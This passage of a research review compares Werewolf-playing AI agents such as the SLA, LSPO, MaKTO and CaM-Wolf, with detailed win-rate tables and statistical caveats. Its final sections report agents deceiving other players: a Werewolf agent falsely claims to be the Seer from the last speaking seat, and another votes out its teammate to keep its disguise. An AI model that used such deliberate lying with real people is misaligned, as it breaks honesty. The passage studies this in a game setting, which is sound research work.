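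In *The Stackelberg Speaker*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe LSPO as a policy trained to select among clustered strategies, and they criticise it and the SLA for reducing conversation to a classification problem. That describes how LSPO learns, but the finished agent writes freely. They also used LSPO as a baseline in their Werewolf games, where the default language model was Gemini 2.5 Flash. They note that models of this kind cannot be fine-tuned directly, so their baseline may have been closer to the version with a separate selector.

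The policy's effect is harder to isolate in LSPO than in the SLA because LSPO moves the policy into the model through fine-tuning. A researcher studying the SLA can hold three candidates fixed and compare the selector's choice with a random one. Studying LSPO requires comparing the model's statements before and after fine-tuning, which may also change how the model reasons, votes and guesses roles.

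### Five rounds of training

Repeating the cycle made the agent win more often, mostly in the first three rounds. Xu and colleagues had the agent from each round play 100 games against a fixed opponent, the final agent from their main three-round experiment, and later added two more rounds:

| Round | Win rate as the Werewolves | Win rate as the village |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
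| 3 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.30 |

With 100 games per figure, the Werewolves' rise of 22 points is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The village's rise of 12 points is less certain, at about two standard errors. The changes after the third round are small enough that they could be noise. Xu and colleagues conclude that performance converges within five rounds.

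They also argue theoretically that LSPO must eventually converge. A finite vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many statements, so adding clusters for long enough would give each statement its own cluster and recover the full game. The argument is correct but doesn't help in practice, because Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 word pieces allows more than 10²⁵⁵ statements of 50 pieces each.

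A plateau in win rate also doesn't show that the agent has reached an equilibrium. The opponent never changes, so the agent could keep doing well against it while developing a habit that another opponent could exploit. To test for this, researchers would have to train a new opponent to beat the finished agent and measure how much it gained.

Better speaking probably explains only part of the improvement. Before each vote, Xu and colleagues asked the agents to guess the other players' roles. Between the first and third rounds, the Werewolves' accuracy rose from 49 to 67 per cent in identifying the Doctor and from 61 to 73 per cent in identifying the Seer. The village's accuracy in identifying Werewolves rose from 59 to 72 per cent. Agents that guess roles better can choose better victims and cast better votes, even if they lie no more often or skilfully than before.

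### Changing the clusters and the strength of DPO

Xu and colleagues tested LSPO's settings in a smaller game with one Werewolf, one Seer and two Villagers. Changing *β* made almost no difference. At 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, the Werewolf's win rate was 0.22 or 0.23 after the first round and 0.25 after the third. The paper's table labels these rows as cluster numbers, probably by mistake, since the middle row exactly matches the default setting in the other test. Training may have been too short for the limit set by *β* to take effect.

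The number of clusters at the start mattered more at first:

| Werewolf clusters at the start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With a single cluster, every statement counts as the same move, so there is nothing to choose between in the first round and the win rate is low. Xu and colleagues conclude from the table that the starting number of clusters has little effect on the final result.

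The table also suggests that, in this small game, having more moves to choose from contributes more to the agent's improvement than repeated fine-tuning does. If each round added one cluster, as in the main experiment, the win rate follows the number of clusters almost exactly, regardless of the round. Two clusters gave 0.20 and 0.22, three gave 0.23 or 0.24, and four or five gave 0.25. An agent with three clusters in its first round did about as well as one that took three rounds to reach three clusters.

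The differences between 0.20 and 0.25 are well within the noise, and the small game is an unusual test. Its Werewolf would win two games in three if the village voted blindly, so a Werewolf that wins only a quarter of them faces a village that uses the Seer very well. In the seven-player game, the number of clusters and the number of fine-tuning rounds increased together, so the rise from 0.54 to 0.76 could come from either. Running several rounds with a fixed number of clusters would separate their effects.

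## What the learned policy adds in games won

Averaged over the two sides, the SLA's win rate is about eight percentage points higher when its trained selector picks among the candidates than when the language model picks among the same ones. About a third of this gain seems to come from choosing statements, and the rest from choosing votes and night actions. The tests are large enough to suggest that the selector helps overall, but too small to show that its choice of statements contributes.

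### The tournament

Xu and colleagues entered the SLA in a round-robin tournament with four other agents. *ReAct* gives the language model the raw game record and asks it to reason before choosing an action. *ReCon*, designed for Avalon, has the model make a plan and then revise it from the other players' perspectives. *Concurrent*, a Werewolf agent from a different team, retrieves key parts of the record and reflects on past games. The fourth is the agent with 13 fixed actions, the only one besides the SLA with a trained policy.

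In each pairing, one kind of agent filled all five village seats and another played both Werewolves, for 100 games. Each kind also played against itself, so there were 25 pairings and 2,500 games. The SLA did best on both sides against every opponent. These are the win rates of the prompted agents against the SLA, with the SLA's results against itself for comparison:

| Agent facing the SLA | As the Werewolves | As the village |
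|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| ReCon | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Concurrent | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| SLA | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The 13-action agent came closest to the SLA as the village, with 0.27.

The tournament compares whole designs, so it doesn't show how much the selector contributes. The SLA also sorts the record and guesses roles, which ReAct doesn't do. Xu and colleagues also had to adapt ReCon and Concurrent to their version of the game, and the original designers might have got better results from them.

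### Removing one part at a time

Xu and colleagues then removed the SLA's main parts one after another and had each reduced version play against the full agent:

| Version | As the Werewolves | As the village |
|---|---|---|
| Full SLA | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Language model picks among the candidates | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Language model writes only one action | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| No role guesses either | 0.54 | 0.16 |

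Generating several candidate moves hardly helps if the language model then chooses among them. Xu and colleagues attribute this to intrinsic bias, meaning that a model that favours certain moves will also favour them when it chooses from a list.

None of these versions picks a candidate at random, so the test can't separate the benefit of being unpredictable from the benefit of having learned which candidates win. Random tactics didn't help Jin and colleagues' One Night agent, which suggests that unpredictability alone helps little, but that was a small test in a different game.

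Guessing roles adds about as much as the selector does. It raises the win rate from 0.54 to 0.61 for the Werewolves and from 0.16 to 0.22 for the village, without any training. Xu and colleagues also tested the agent with the selector but with simpler role guesses, removing the cited evidence, the written reasoning and finally the reliability scores. With all three gone, the agent had win rates of 0.62 as the Werewolves and 0.23 as the village, about the same as with full role guesses and no selector.

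### How much could be chance

The standard error of the difference between two win rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, each from *n* games, is

√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* ).

For win rates of 0.70 and 0.61 over 100 games each, the standard error of the difference is about 0.067. The gap of 0.09 is about 1.35 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 18 per cent of the time. The village's gap of 0.07 is about 1.1 standard errors, so neither result is convincing by itself.

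Combining the results from both sides gives a stronger test. When the SLA plays against itself, every game has one winning side, so its win rates as the Werewolves and as the village add up to 1. If the selector made no difference, the win rates of the version without it against the SLA should also add up to about 1, but they add up to only 0.61 + 0.23 = 0.84. The standard error of that sum is about 0.064, so the shortfall is about 2.5 standard errors, which would occur by chance only a little over 1 per cent of the time.

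The selector therefore probably helps the agent win. The average gain across the two sides is 8 points, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 2 to 14.

These calculations assume 100 games per result, the number Xu and colleagues report for the tournament and several other tests. Xu and colleagues also report a spread for each rate, such as 0.03 for the SLA's 0.70. If the spread is a standard error, a value that small would require more than 200 independent games, and the evidence would be somewhat stronger than calculated here.

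### Speech apart from votes and night actions

One test separates what the selector adds through speech from what it adds through votes and night actions. Xu and colleagues compared three versions of the agent:

| Who decides the statements | Who decides votes and night actions | As the Werewolves | As the village |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selector | Selector | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Language model | Selector | 0.66 | 0.28 |
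| Language model | Language model | 0.61 | 0.22 |

Compared with the bottom row, using the selector to choose votes and night actions adds 5 points for the Werewolves and 6 for the village. Using it to choose statements as well adds another 4 points for the Werewolves and 2 for the village.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the sides differ because Villagers can be honest and concentrate on finding and voting out the Werewolves, while Werewolves have to invent convincing statements. That makes sense, but even the Werewolves gained slightly more from better votes and kills than from better statements.

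The gains from speech are well within sampling error. With 100 games per version, the gap between the Werewolves' win rates of 0.70 and 0.66 is about 0.6 standard errors, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 9-point loss to a 17-point gain. Combining the results for the two sides strengthens the evidence only a little. Without selected statements, the agent's win rates add up to 0.94, which is 0.9 standard errors below 1. A 4-point gap would need about 1,100 games per version to reach two standard errors, and the village's 2-point gap would need about 4,100.

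The difference between the sides is even less certain. Statement selection helped the Werewolves 2 points more than it helped the village, but the standard error of that comparison is around 10 points, so the difference that Xu and colleagues explain may not exist.

The test has a problem that more games wouldn't solve. The language model writes only one statement when it decides what to say, while the selector chooses from three. The 4 points therefore include any benefit from writing alternatives as well as from choosing among them. The earlier removal test suggests that alternatives add little by themselves, but that test also covered votes and night actions.

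There is also no version in which the selector chooses only the statements. Speech and votes may depend on each other. For example, a Werewolf who falsely accuses the Seer wastes the lie by voting for someone else. If a version with only selected statements had a win rate of 0.68 as the Werewolves, speech would have added 7 points to the prompted agent, and votes and night actions 2 more. The split of the Werewolves' 9-point gain between speech and actions would then depend on which the researchers added first.

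The selector also learned to vote in games where it chose its own statements. In the middle row of the table, it votes after statements it did not choose, which may make its votes slightly worse. If so, the test overstates the value of selecting statements.

Talking matters far more to the village than choosing among statements. The SLA's village won 6 per cent of its games when silent and 30 per cent when it could speak, a gain of 24 points. The three prompted agents in the tournament gained between 11 and 18 points from speaking. A language model that writes a single statement therefore already provides most of the value of discussion.

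Xu and colleagues found that their Werewolves sometimes contradicted their own lies, for instance by claiming to be the Doctor one day and saying the next day that they had no information from the night. The selector learned to avoid some of these contradictions and some accidental confessions, and that alone could win games. A 4-point gain for the Werewolves, even if real, therefore wouldn't mean that the selector made them lie more.

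In another game, *Among Us*, ratings based on win rates tracked how well crewmates detected imposters but did not reflect the imposters' deception at all. Mirakhor (2026) found this in more than 8,700 games played by 21 families of language models on AmongUs-X, a benchmark Mirakhor built. Agents report what they believe at fixed points during meetings, so that deception can be measured separately from winning.

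### One agent among six people

The largest gain for a single agent came in games with people. Xu and colleagues recruited 160 participants and put 140 of them into 20 groups of seven. Each group played 30 games in random order. In ten games, an SLA agent took one of the seven seats. In another ten, a prompted agent with role guesses did. The last ten games had only human players. These are the results for the player in the seventh seat, from 100 games per side:

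| Player joining six people | As a Werewolf | As a village player |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted agent | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| SLA | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Another person | 0.66 | 0.38 |

As a Werewolf, the SLA had a win rate 13 points higher than the prompted agent's, a difference of 1.9 standard errors. Averaged over both sides, the difference was 10 points, or 2.1 standard errors. That is a large effect for one player, since all its teammates were human (one when it played as a Werewolf, four when it played for the village).

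The same groups played with both agents, so differences in skill between groups should largely cancel out. Games within a group are not fully independent, so the standard errors are approximate. Participants knew which player was the AI and may have treated it differently, though this applied to both agents.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the SLA plays at a human level. The results are consistent with that, but a true difference of 10 points in either direction could easily go unnoticed. Participants also only had to be adults fluent in English, so they were not necessarily good at Werewolf.

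The all-human games show how much these rates vary by chance. The village won 38 per cent of the 100 games in which the seventh player was on its side. In the other 100, the seventh player was a Werewolf and won 66 per cent, so the village won 34 per cent. The village's chances should have been the same in both sets, since all the players were human. The 4-point difference is as large as the Werewolves' gain in the speech test.

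The remaining 20 participants each played ten games with six SLA agents. They won 0.67 of their games as a Werewolf and 0.28 as a village player, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for an SLA agent in the same seat. These small differences don't show that the SLA plays better than people. The human players' teammates were SLA agents, so the result depends only partly on how the person played.

In the same setup, a prompted agent won 61% of its games as a Werewolf. This is no better than the win rate when both Werewolves were prompted agents, although replacing one Werewolf should lower the win rate less than replacing both. Chance probably affected at least one of these figures.

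Teammates also complicate the human study in the 2023 version of the paper. Each of the 80 participants played ten games, which gave them time to learn the agents' habits and exploit them. But their teammates were also agents, so a weaker kind of agent weakened both the person's opponents and the person's own team. On the village side, the person had four agents as teammates and only two as opponents, so weaker agents could even have lowered the person's win rate. Researchers could measure exploitability more cleanly by having a team of people play repeatedly against two agents.

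### Other language models and other numbers of players

The selector works from embeddings of text, so it can choose among candidates written by a model it has never trained with. Xu and colleagues trained it with gpt-3.5-turbo and then connected it to three other models without further training. Each model played 100 games against the SLA with the selector and 100 in which the model picked among the candidates itself:

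| Proposer | Model picks | Selector picks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 0.11 | 0.21 |

Xu and colleagues do not say which side the models played. The win rates appear to be for the village, since gpt-3.5-turbo also won 0.23 of its games as the village when it chose its own actions.

The three gains average 9 points, about 2.8 standard errors. The selector therefore seems to have learned something useful about Werewolf in general, beyond correcting gpt-3.5-turbo's particular habits. It could still be correcting habits that all four models share, such as excessive caution.

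The transfer results are more useful as confirmation than the other tests in the paper because each model has its own comparison, so a lucky result for GPT-4 would not affect the other two. The tournament and the removal tests all compare reduced versions of the agent with the same SLA results, 0.70 and 0.30. If luck had raised those results, every gap would look too large. Some of the tests also seem to reuse the same results for the prompted agent.

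The selector may also transfer to games with one more or one fewer player. With the selector from the seven-player game, the win rate rose from 0.18 to 0.23 with six players and from 0.27 to 0.30 with eight. If each rate comes from 100 games, both gains are smaller than one standard error. Xu and colleagues recommend retraining the selector for a new version of the game and don't expect it to transfer if the winning conditions change.

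### LSPO against its rivals

LSPO clearly beats prompted agents, but there is little evidence that it wins more often than the SLA. In the 2025 paper, Xu and colleagues had five agents play 100 games per side against the LSPO agent from the third round of training:

| Agent facing LSPO | As the Werewolves | As the village |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| ReCon | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| Agent with 13 fixed actions | 0.66 | 0.21 |
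| SLA | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| LSPO | 0.73 | 0.27 |

ReAct's two rates add up to 0.74, more than four standard errors below 1. The SLA's add up to 0.94, only about one standard error below 1. Both agents with a separate trained policy did better than both prompted agents on each side, as they did against the SLA's Werewolves in the 2024 tournament.

The agents may not have used the same language model. LSPO runs on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but Xu and colleagues say they implemented ReAct, ReCon and the SLA as in the original papers, and the original SLA mainly used gpt-3.5-turbo. ReAct also won 0.58 of its games as the Werewolves, while LSPO won 0.54 against the same opponent after its first round of training. If both used the Llama model, a full round of training left LSPO no better than plain prompting. This is possible, since the gap is well within the noise, but it seems more likely that ReAct had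 a stronger model.

If so, the comparison understates what LSPO's training achieved, because the agent started out weaker than its rivals and ended up stronger. Testing an untrained Llama agent against the same opponent would have shown how much it improved.

Xu and colleagues also tested what each part of LSPO contributes in the first round:

| Version | As the Werewolves | As the village |
|---|---|---|
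| Full LSPO | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Without fine-tuning | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Without policy learning | 0.38 | 0.12 |

The version without fine-tuning still has a learned policy, and its win rate as the Werewolves was 7 percentage points lower than the full agent's. That gap is about one standard error if each win rate comes from 100 games.

The version without policy learning still fine-tunes the model, but uses gpt-3.5 to label which statements are preferable. It did 16 points worse as the Werewolves, a difference of 2.3 standard errors. This is good evidence that solving the simplified game produces better training labels than gpt-3.5 does. It doesn't show that learning a policy adds 16 points to plain prompting, because training on gpt-3.5's labels may have made the model worse. A stronger model might also give better labels than gpt-3.5.

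### Tests by another group

Outside researchers have found gains for both designs with newer models. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CaM-Wolf*, had agents play against ReAct for 50 games per side. When both sides used the same language model, the results were:

| Agent | Language model | As the Werewolves | As the village |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| SLA | GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.34 |
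| ReAct | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| SLA | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| LSPO | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.82 | 0.34 |

Averaged over both sides and both models, the SLA's win rate was 8.5 percentage points higher than ReAct's, a difference of about 2.9 standard errors. LSPO's average gain with Qwen was 8 points, or about 1.9 standard errors. Because the base model is the same, this comparison avoids the main problem in the 2025 paper. The averages for LSPO and the SLA with Qwen differ by only one point, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer LSPO.

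LSPO's advantage was smaller against a ReAct agent using GPT-4o. LSPO with Qwen won 0.72 of its games as the Werewolves and 0.24 as the village, while an untrained ReAct agent with Qwen won 0.70 and 0.18.

The SLA's Werewolves did almost exactly as well in the newer tests as in 2024, when they won 84% of games against a ReAct village. Its village did worse, winning 34% and 30% of games against ReAct's Werewolves in the newer tests, compared with 46% in 2024. The newer models may play better as Werewolves, although differences between the two setups could also explain the drop.

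These results are valuable because a different group ran the games, using different models and a prompted opponent. In most of the original tests, the opponent was the SLA, and the selector had trained by playing with and against copies of itself. But the new games tested the SLA as a whole. In the 2024 removal tests, role guesses accounted for a little under half of the SLA's advantage over ReAct, so the selector may account for only about half of the 8.5 points. Zhang and colleagues also describe only LSPO as training-based, so it is unclear how they obtained the SLA's selector.

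An earlier experiment by much the same group found no advantage from a learned policy on the Werewolf side. In *The Stackelberg Speaker*, Zhang and colleagues ran 500 games with Gemini 2.5 Flash and drew each player at random from six kinds of agent. ReAct won 79.0 per cent of its games as a Werewolf, the SLA 77.1 and LSPO 72.8. The order reversed on the village side, where LSPO won 24.9 per cent, the SLA 20.6 and ReAct 17.5.

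With two Werewolves per game, each kind of agent filled about 167 Werewolf seats. The SLA's 2-point deficit is therefore less than half a standard error, and LSPO's 6-point deficit is about 1.3 standard errors. Mixed teams also make differences harder to detect, because a Werewolf's partner was usually a different kind of agent. In the 2024 study, however, a single SLA Werewolf with a human partner beat the prompted agent by 13 points, and no comparable gain appeared with Gemini.

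## Separate policies compared with directly trained and newer models

The original SLA results come from gpt-3.5-turbo and the LSPO results from an 8-billion-parameter model, so they are a poor guide to what models can do today. Instead of using a separate selector, researchers can now train a larger language model to play Werewolf directly or prompt a newer model without further training.

### Training one model to decide and speak

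*Multi-agent KTO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-72B directly, so its agent, MaKTO, has no separate policy. The agent plays a nine-player game with three Werewolves, three Villagers, a Seer, a Witch and a Guard, who protects one player each night.

The model first learned by imitation. Seventeen experienced players annotated 331 games with their reasons for each speech, vote and night action. Ye and colleagues turned the annotated games into about 12,000 training examples, then added 12,000 general-purpose examples and about 750 explanations of jargon and tactics. Some of these explain how a Werewolf can pose as the Seer, so the model was taught about false role claims before it played any games.

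The second stage used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). DPO, the method in LSPO, needs a preferred and a rejected answer to the same situation. KTO needs only one answer, labelled desirable or unacceptable, which suits a game where each speech happens once. If *r* is the logarithm of how much likelier the answer has become since training began, the loss is

λ₁ · [1 − σ( *β*(*r* − *z*) )] for a desirable answer,

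λ₂ · [1 − σ( *β*(*z* − *r*) )] for an unacceptable one,

where *z* measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point on average, and σ and *β* work as in DPO. Ye and colleagues had 12,000 desirable answers and 8,000 unacceptable ones. They set λ₁ to 0.7 and λ₂ to 1, which gives the two groups about equal total weight (8,400 against 8,000).

The labels apply to single decisions rather than whole games. A Werewolf's speech is labeled desirable if the speaker survives the vote and unacceptable if the village votes the speaker out. A strong language model such as GPT-4o also checks speeches against the observable facts of the game. A false Seer claim can pass both tests if it fits the public record.

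In tests with the 14B model, labelling every decision by who won the game gave an average win rate of 0.458, against 0.545 for the step-by-step labels. This agrees with the unstable results that Zhang and colleagues got from training on wins alone.

### A narrow lead over a two-stage agent

Ye and colleagues compared MaKTO with a two-stage agent they call Mix. It follows the design of Wu and colleagues, in which a trained policy makes a decision and a language model then puts it into words. Mix is therefore closer to the Thinker than to the SLA, which chooses among finished candidates. Ye and colleagues did not test the SLA's design, though they criticise it for being limited to the candidates it generates.

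Each pair of agents played 100 games, 50 on each side:

| Opponent | MaKTO-72B | Mix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 14B, imitation only | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 72B, imitation only | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Each other | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Average, counting 0.50 for self-play | 0.61 | 0.55 |

The 6-point gap between the averages is about 2.4 standard errors, so MaKTO is probably the better agent against this set of opponents. Half of the gap comes from the games against GPT-4o. When MaKTO and Mix played each other, MaKTO's lead was only 0.6 standard errors, and the 14B version of MaKTO lost to Mix 45 games to 55.

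Mix was a strong opponent, with the second-highest average, but a better two-stage agent was probably possible. It played well as the village but badly as the Werewolves, and Ye and colleagues attribute the bad play to overly aggressive strategies and contradictions. Its speech also made it easier to recognise as an AI. Human players correctly judged whether Mix was a person or an AI 76.1 per cent of the time, compared with 48.9 per cent for MaKTO and 53.0 per cent for the 72B model trained only by imitation. The model that words Mix's decisions therefore probably lacked the training on expert speeches. Giving it that training would have shown whether MaKTO wins because one model both decides and speaks, or only because it talks more like a Werewolf player.

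MaKTO may also have trained against Mix. The paper's main text includes an agent of this kind among the training opponents, but the list in the appendix does not.

The directly trained agent transferred to new rules more easily than the agent with a separate policy, but it did not clearly outperform a prompted model under those rules. When Ye and colleagues replaced the Guard with a Hunter, Mix's policy no longer worked, while MaKTO could still play. MaKTO's win rate against GPT-4o fell from 0.65 to 0.46, and MaKTO and GPT-4o had almost the same average win rate (0.563 and 0.560).

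MaKTO won 12 of 20 games against strong human players, each of whom had played at least 1,000 games. It won five of ten games as the village and seven of ten as the Werewolves.

The evidence on deception is indirect. Ye and colleagues had MaKTO play the Werewolves in 50 games against GPT-4o and counted the village's mistakes. The Witch poisoned an innocent player 48 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent against the imitation-only model, a difference of about 1.6 standard errors. The Guard protected a Werewolf 34.7 per cent of the time, compared with 33.6 per cent. More mistakes suggest more convincing Werewolves, but they don't show whether MaKTO lied more often, lied better or kept quiet more skilfully.

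### Direct training against the SLA and LSPO

*CaM-Wolf* offers a closer comparison. Zhang and colleagues reran the SLA and LSPO, and also trained Qwen2.5-72B with reinforcement learning to guess roles and justify its guesses. For each correct guess, they deleted a piece of evidence the model had cited and checked whether the guess changed. If it didn't, the model lost reward for citing irrelevant evidence. The reward did not depend on winning or persuading anyone, and the finished agent has no selection step.

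When every agent used Qwen2.5-72B and the opponent was a ReAct agent, CaM-Wolf won 70 per cent of its games, averaged over both sides. LSPO won 58 per cent and the SLA 57 per cent, and CaM-Wolf led each by about two standard errors. Most of the advantage came from the village side, where CaM-Wolf won 52 per cent, compared with 34 for LSPO and 30 for the SLA. As the Werewolves, it won 88 per cent, compared with 82 for LSPO and 84 for the SLA.

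The SLA in these games may not have had a trained selector, so this is not good evidence that direct training works better than a selector.

The result suggests that a selector cannot improve an agent's role guesses. The SLA's guesses come from an unchanged language model, and its selector relies on them. CaM-Wolf guessed 32.6 per cent of roles correctly after the second day's discussion, compared with 27.2 per cent for the SLA. In the separate fine-tuning study by Zhang and colleagues, training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at identifying the Werewolves from about 0.46 to 0.65.

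A better language model can make up for the lack of direct training. Against a GPT-4o ReAct agent, the SLA on GPT-4o and CaM-Wolf on Qwen both won 60 per cent of games. Plain ReAct on Qwen won 44 per cent against the same opponent but 62 per cent against GPT-4o-mini. Changing the opponent's model made an 18-point difference, about twice the average gain from the SLA's whole design in these tests.

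Zhang and colleagues also had 16 volunteers play five-player games, each with one person and four agents drawn from the kinds being compared. The SLA won 38.8 per cent of its games, LSPO 42.9 and CaM-Wolf 46.8. Each kind of agent appeared about 64 times, so those gaps could easily be due to chance. The votes they received differed much more, averaging 2.23 per game for the SLA, 0.46 for LSPO and 0.21 for CaM-Wolf, so the other players found the two directly trained agents far less suspicious.

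### Newer models that are only prompted

Google's Game Arena has language models play one another at chess, poker and Werewolf. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports 31,472 Werewolf games among eight models, which were chosen in February 2026 and given no extra training or tools. The roles are the same as in the SLA's game, with a fourth Villager added. Players discuss for up to two rounds a day, and everyone learns the role of each player who leaves the game.

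| Model | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 151 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 124 |
| GPT-5.2 | 122 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 50 |
| Grok 4 | 39 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0 |

The weakest model has a rating of 0. Under the usual Elo formula, the best model should beat the weakest in about 70 per cent of the games that one wins and the other loses.

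Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also rated each model by role. In every role, the two Gemini models helped their side and GPT-5 mini hurt its side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning did badly as the Seer, perhaps because they drew suspicion when they shared what they knew.

The Werewolf rating is based on games won and does not measure how often a model lies. The researchers tried several measures of behaviour, such as how often key roles survive and how accurately players identify opponents, but these barely differed between models. They did not count false role claims, but others could do so from the full game records they published, which include the models' reasoning where available.

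A newer model played differently in tests of the rules. Gemini 3 Pro Preview controlled all eight players in 500 games under standard rules, and the village won 73.4 per cent of them. Blind voting without a Doctor would give the village a win rate of 8/35, or about 23 per cent, so the extra Villager explains only part of the village's success. The Seer typically announced their role at once, and the Doctor then guarded the Seer every night. The village's win rate fell to 56.7 per cent after the rules were changed to ban the Doctor from self-guarding and from guarding the same player twice running, and to alter ties and speaking order.

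Language models prompted to play the Seer in 2023 and 2024 tended to hide what they knew. If newer models no longer do this, a selector has one less habit to correct. It could still help randomise choices, since the newer models in Foster's matching-pennies tests randomised poorly without a random-number tool.

### Selecting and rewriting in newer agents

The agent in *Beyond What to Say* has a selection step and runs on gpt-5.6-luna, a 2026 model. It can speak at any time, up to four times a day. After a new message or a pause, it writes one quick reaction and three more considered thoughts about what to say. The language model then scores each thought from 1 to 5 based on factors such as strategic value and the risk of exposing a secret.

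If nobody in particular is due to speak, the agent voices its best considered thought only if it scores at least 4.0. The threshold for interrupting someone else's turn is 4.3. Otherwise the agent usually stays silent, although it sometimes voices the quick reaction. The SLA's selector has no option for complete silence.

However, the scorer is a prompted model and doesn't learn from the results of games. In the SLA's removal test, letting the language model pick among its own candidates added almost nothing. A newer model may be a better judge, but the researchers compared their agent with one that speaks at random when any player may speak, so the experiment doesn't measure what a trained scorer would add.

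When the agent plays the Possessed, a human who wins with the Werewolves, its false claims to be the Seer are also largely fixed in advance. The program puts advice to pose as the Seer into the agent's memory with a weight of one million, so the agent almost always retrieves it. These claims are therefore weak evidence of how the agent selects what to say.

In *The Stackelberg Speaker*, Zhang and colleagues instead train a small model, the Refiner, to rewrite statements written by a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Refiner earns more reward the more its version raises the probability of replies the speaker wants from the next player, relative to unwanted replies. A frozen copy of Qwen2.5-72B estimates those probabilities.

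The Refiner raised ReAct's overall win rate from 35.0 to 39.7 per cent and LSPO's from 38.6 to 44.7. LSPO's Werewolves improved most, from 72.8 to 84.2 per cent, a difference of about 2.6 standard errors. The Refiner can add new ideas to a statement, including false ones, and its reward does not depend on truth. Comparing each statement before and after rewriting would show how many lies it adds.

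### What a separate policy still offers

A separate policy can be trained for a model whose weights the researcher cannot change, including the many strong models that are available only through an API. It can also be reused with other models, as when Xu and colleagues connected the SLA's selector to three models it had not trained with. MaKTO's training changes one set of Qwen weights, so it would have to be repeated for a better base model.

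The selector's network is small, while Ye and colleagues needed 32 A100 graphics processors to train their 72B model. But the proposer also uses compute. Each of the selector's 10 million training decisions requires a set of candidates, and during play the language model writes three statements for each one used. CaM-Wolf's training took only about six hours on 16 processors, so a selector does not always require less compute.

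The selector's clearest advantage for studying deception is that it gives every candidate a probability, so a researcher can see whether an honest alternative was available and how strongly the agent preferred the lie. With a directly trained model, a researcher can compare the probability of a sentence before and after training, but the strategy and the wording change together. A false Seer claim may become more likely because the model has learned to lie more, or because it has learned to sound confident. LSPO falls in between, since it computes a strategy separately and then trains the model to follow it.

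Direct training can improve an agent more than a separate selector can, because it can teach the model to say things it would rarely have proposed and to read the other players better. A stronger proposer gives the selector better candidates, but the selector can add less if the proposer also ranks its best candidate first more often. The two methods can be combined, for instance by training a selector on candidates from MaKTO, but nobody appears to have tried this.

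### The missing test on a 2026 model

No published experiment appears to pair a trained selector with a 2026 model. The newest model in published tests of the SLA's design is Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, and with that model the SLA was not clearly better than ReAct.

In a direct test, one 2026 model would write three candidates per turn, and a trained selector, the model itself or a random draw would choose among them. The SLA's removal test left out the random draw. Comparing the selector fairly with direct training would also require the same base model and similar training data. *CaM-Wolf* comes closest to this, but it used a 2024 model and an SLA whose selector may not have been trained.

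## Lies and false role claims seen in the games

Xu and colleagues published no count of lies for the SLA or LSPO, so we can't tell from their work whether a learned policy makes an agent lie more. They published examples, a few complete games and a map of the kinds of statement their agents make. Other researchers have measured deception by prompted agents, mostly from the agents' own reports.

### A false claim that nobody can answer

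In one SLA game, a Werewolf agent speaks last before the vote, and nobody has claimed to be the Seer. The agent claims to be the Seer and says it checked player_4 in the night, "and he is a Werewolf". Player_4 is innocent. In its private reasoning, the agent gives speaking last and the lack of a rival claim as its reasons for lying now.

Both reasons are sound. Each survivor speaks only once a day, so player_4 cannot deny the accusation, and the real Seer, if still alive, can only vote. The lie also doesn't have to last long, because with six players alive, a wrong vote followed by a successful kill ends the game before anyone can compare stories.

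The Werewolf also asks the Doctor for protection that night. A Doctor who believes the claim will guard a player nobody will attack, so the kill is sure to succeed.

Chances to tell this lie from the last seat are fairly rare. If roles are random and six players are alive, a Werewolf speaks last a third of the time, and the Seer must also have stayed silent or died. In the sample turn described earlier, player_4 made much the same claim with two players still to speak, which is riskier. An agent that learned to save the lie for the last seat could therefore tell it less often and win more.

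### Voting against a teammate

A Werewolf can also deceive the village without saying anything false. In another example from Xu and colleagues, the Seer has accused player_6, the agent's fellow Werewolf. The agent votes for player_6 too, reasoning that suspicion of its teammate is already high and that the vote will help it keep its disguise.

Sacrificing the teammate works because votes are public. If all four village players are going to vote for player_6, the teammate is lost whatever the agent does. After the next kill, the agent has to survive a vote among the four remaining players. Villagers with no clues would find it one time in four, but villagers who remember it defending a Werewolf are much more likely to. The sacrifice would be a mistake if only two village players were ready to vote for player_6 and the others abstained, because the two Werewolves could force a tie by voting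 together for someone else.

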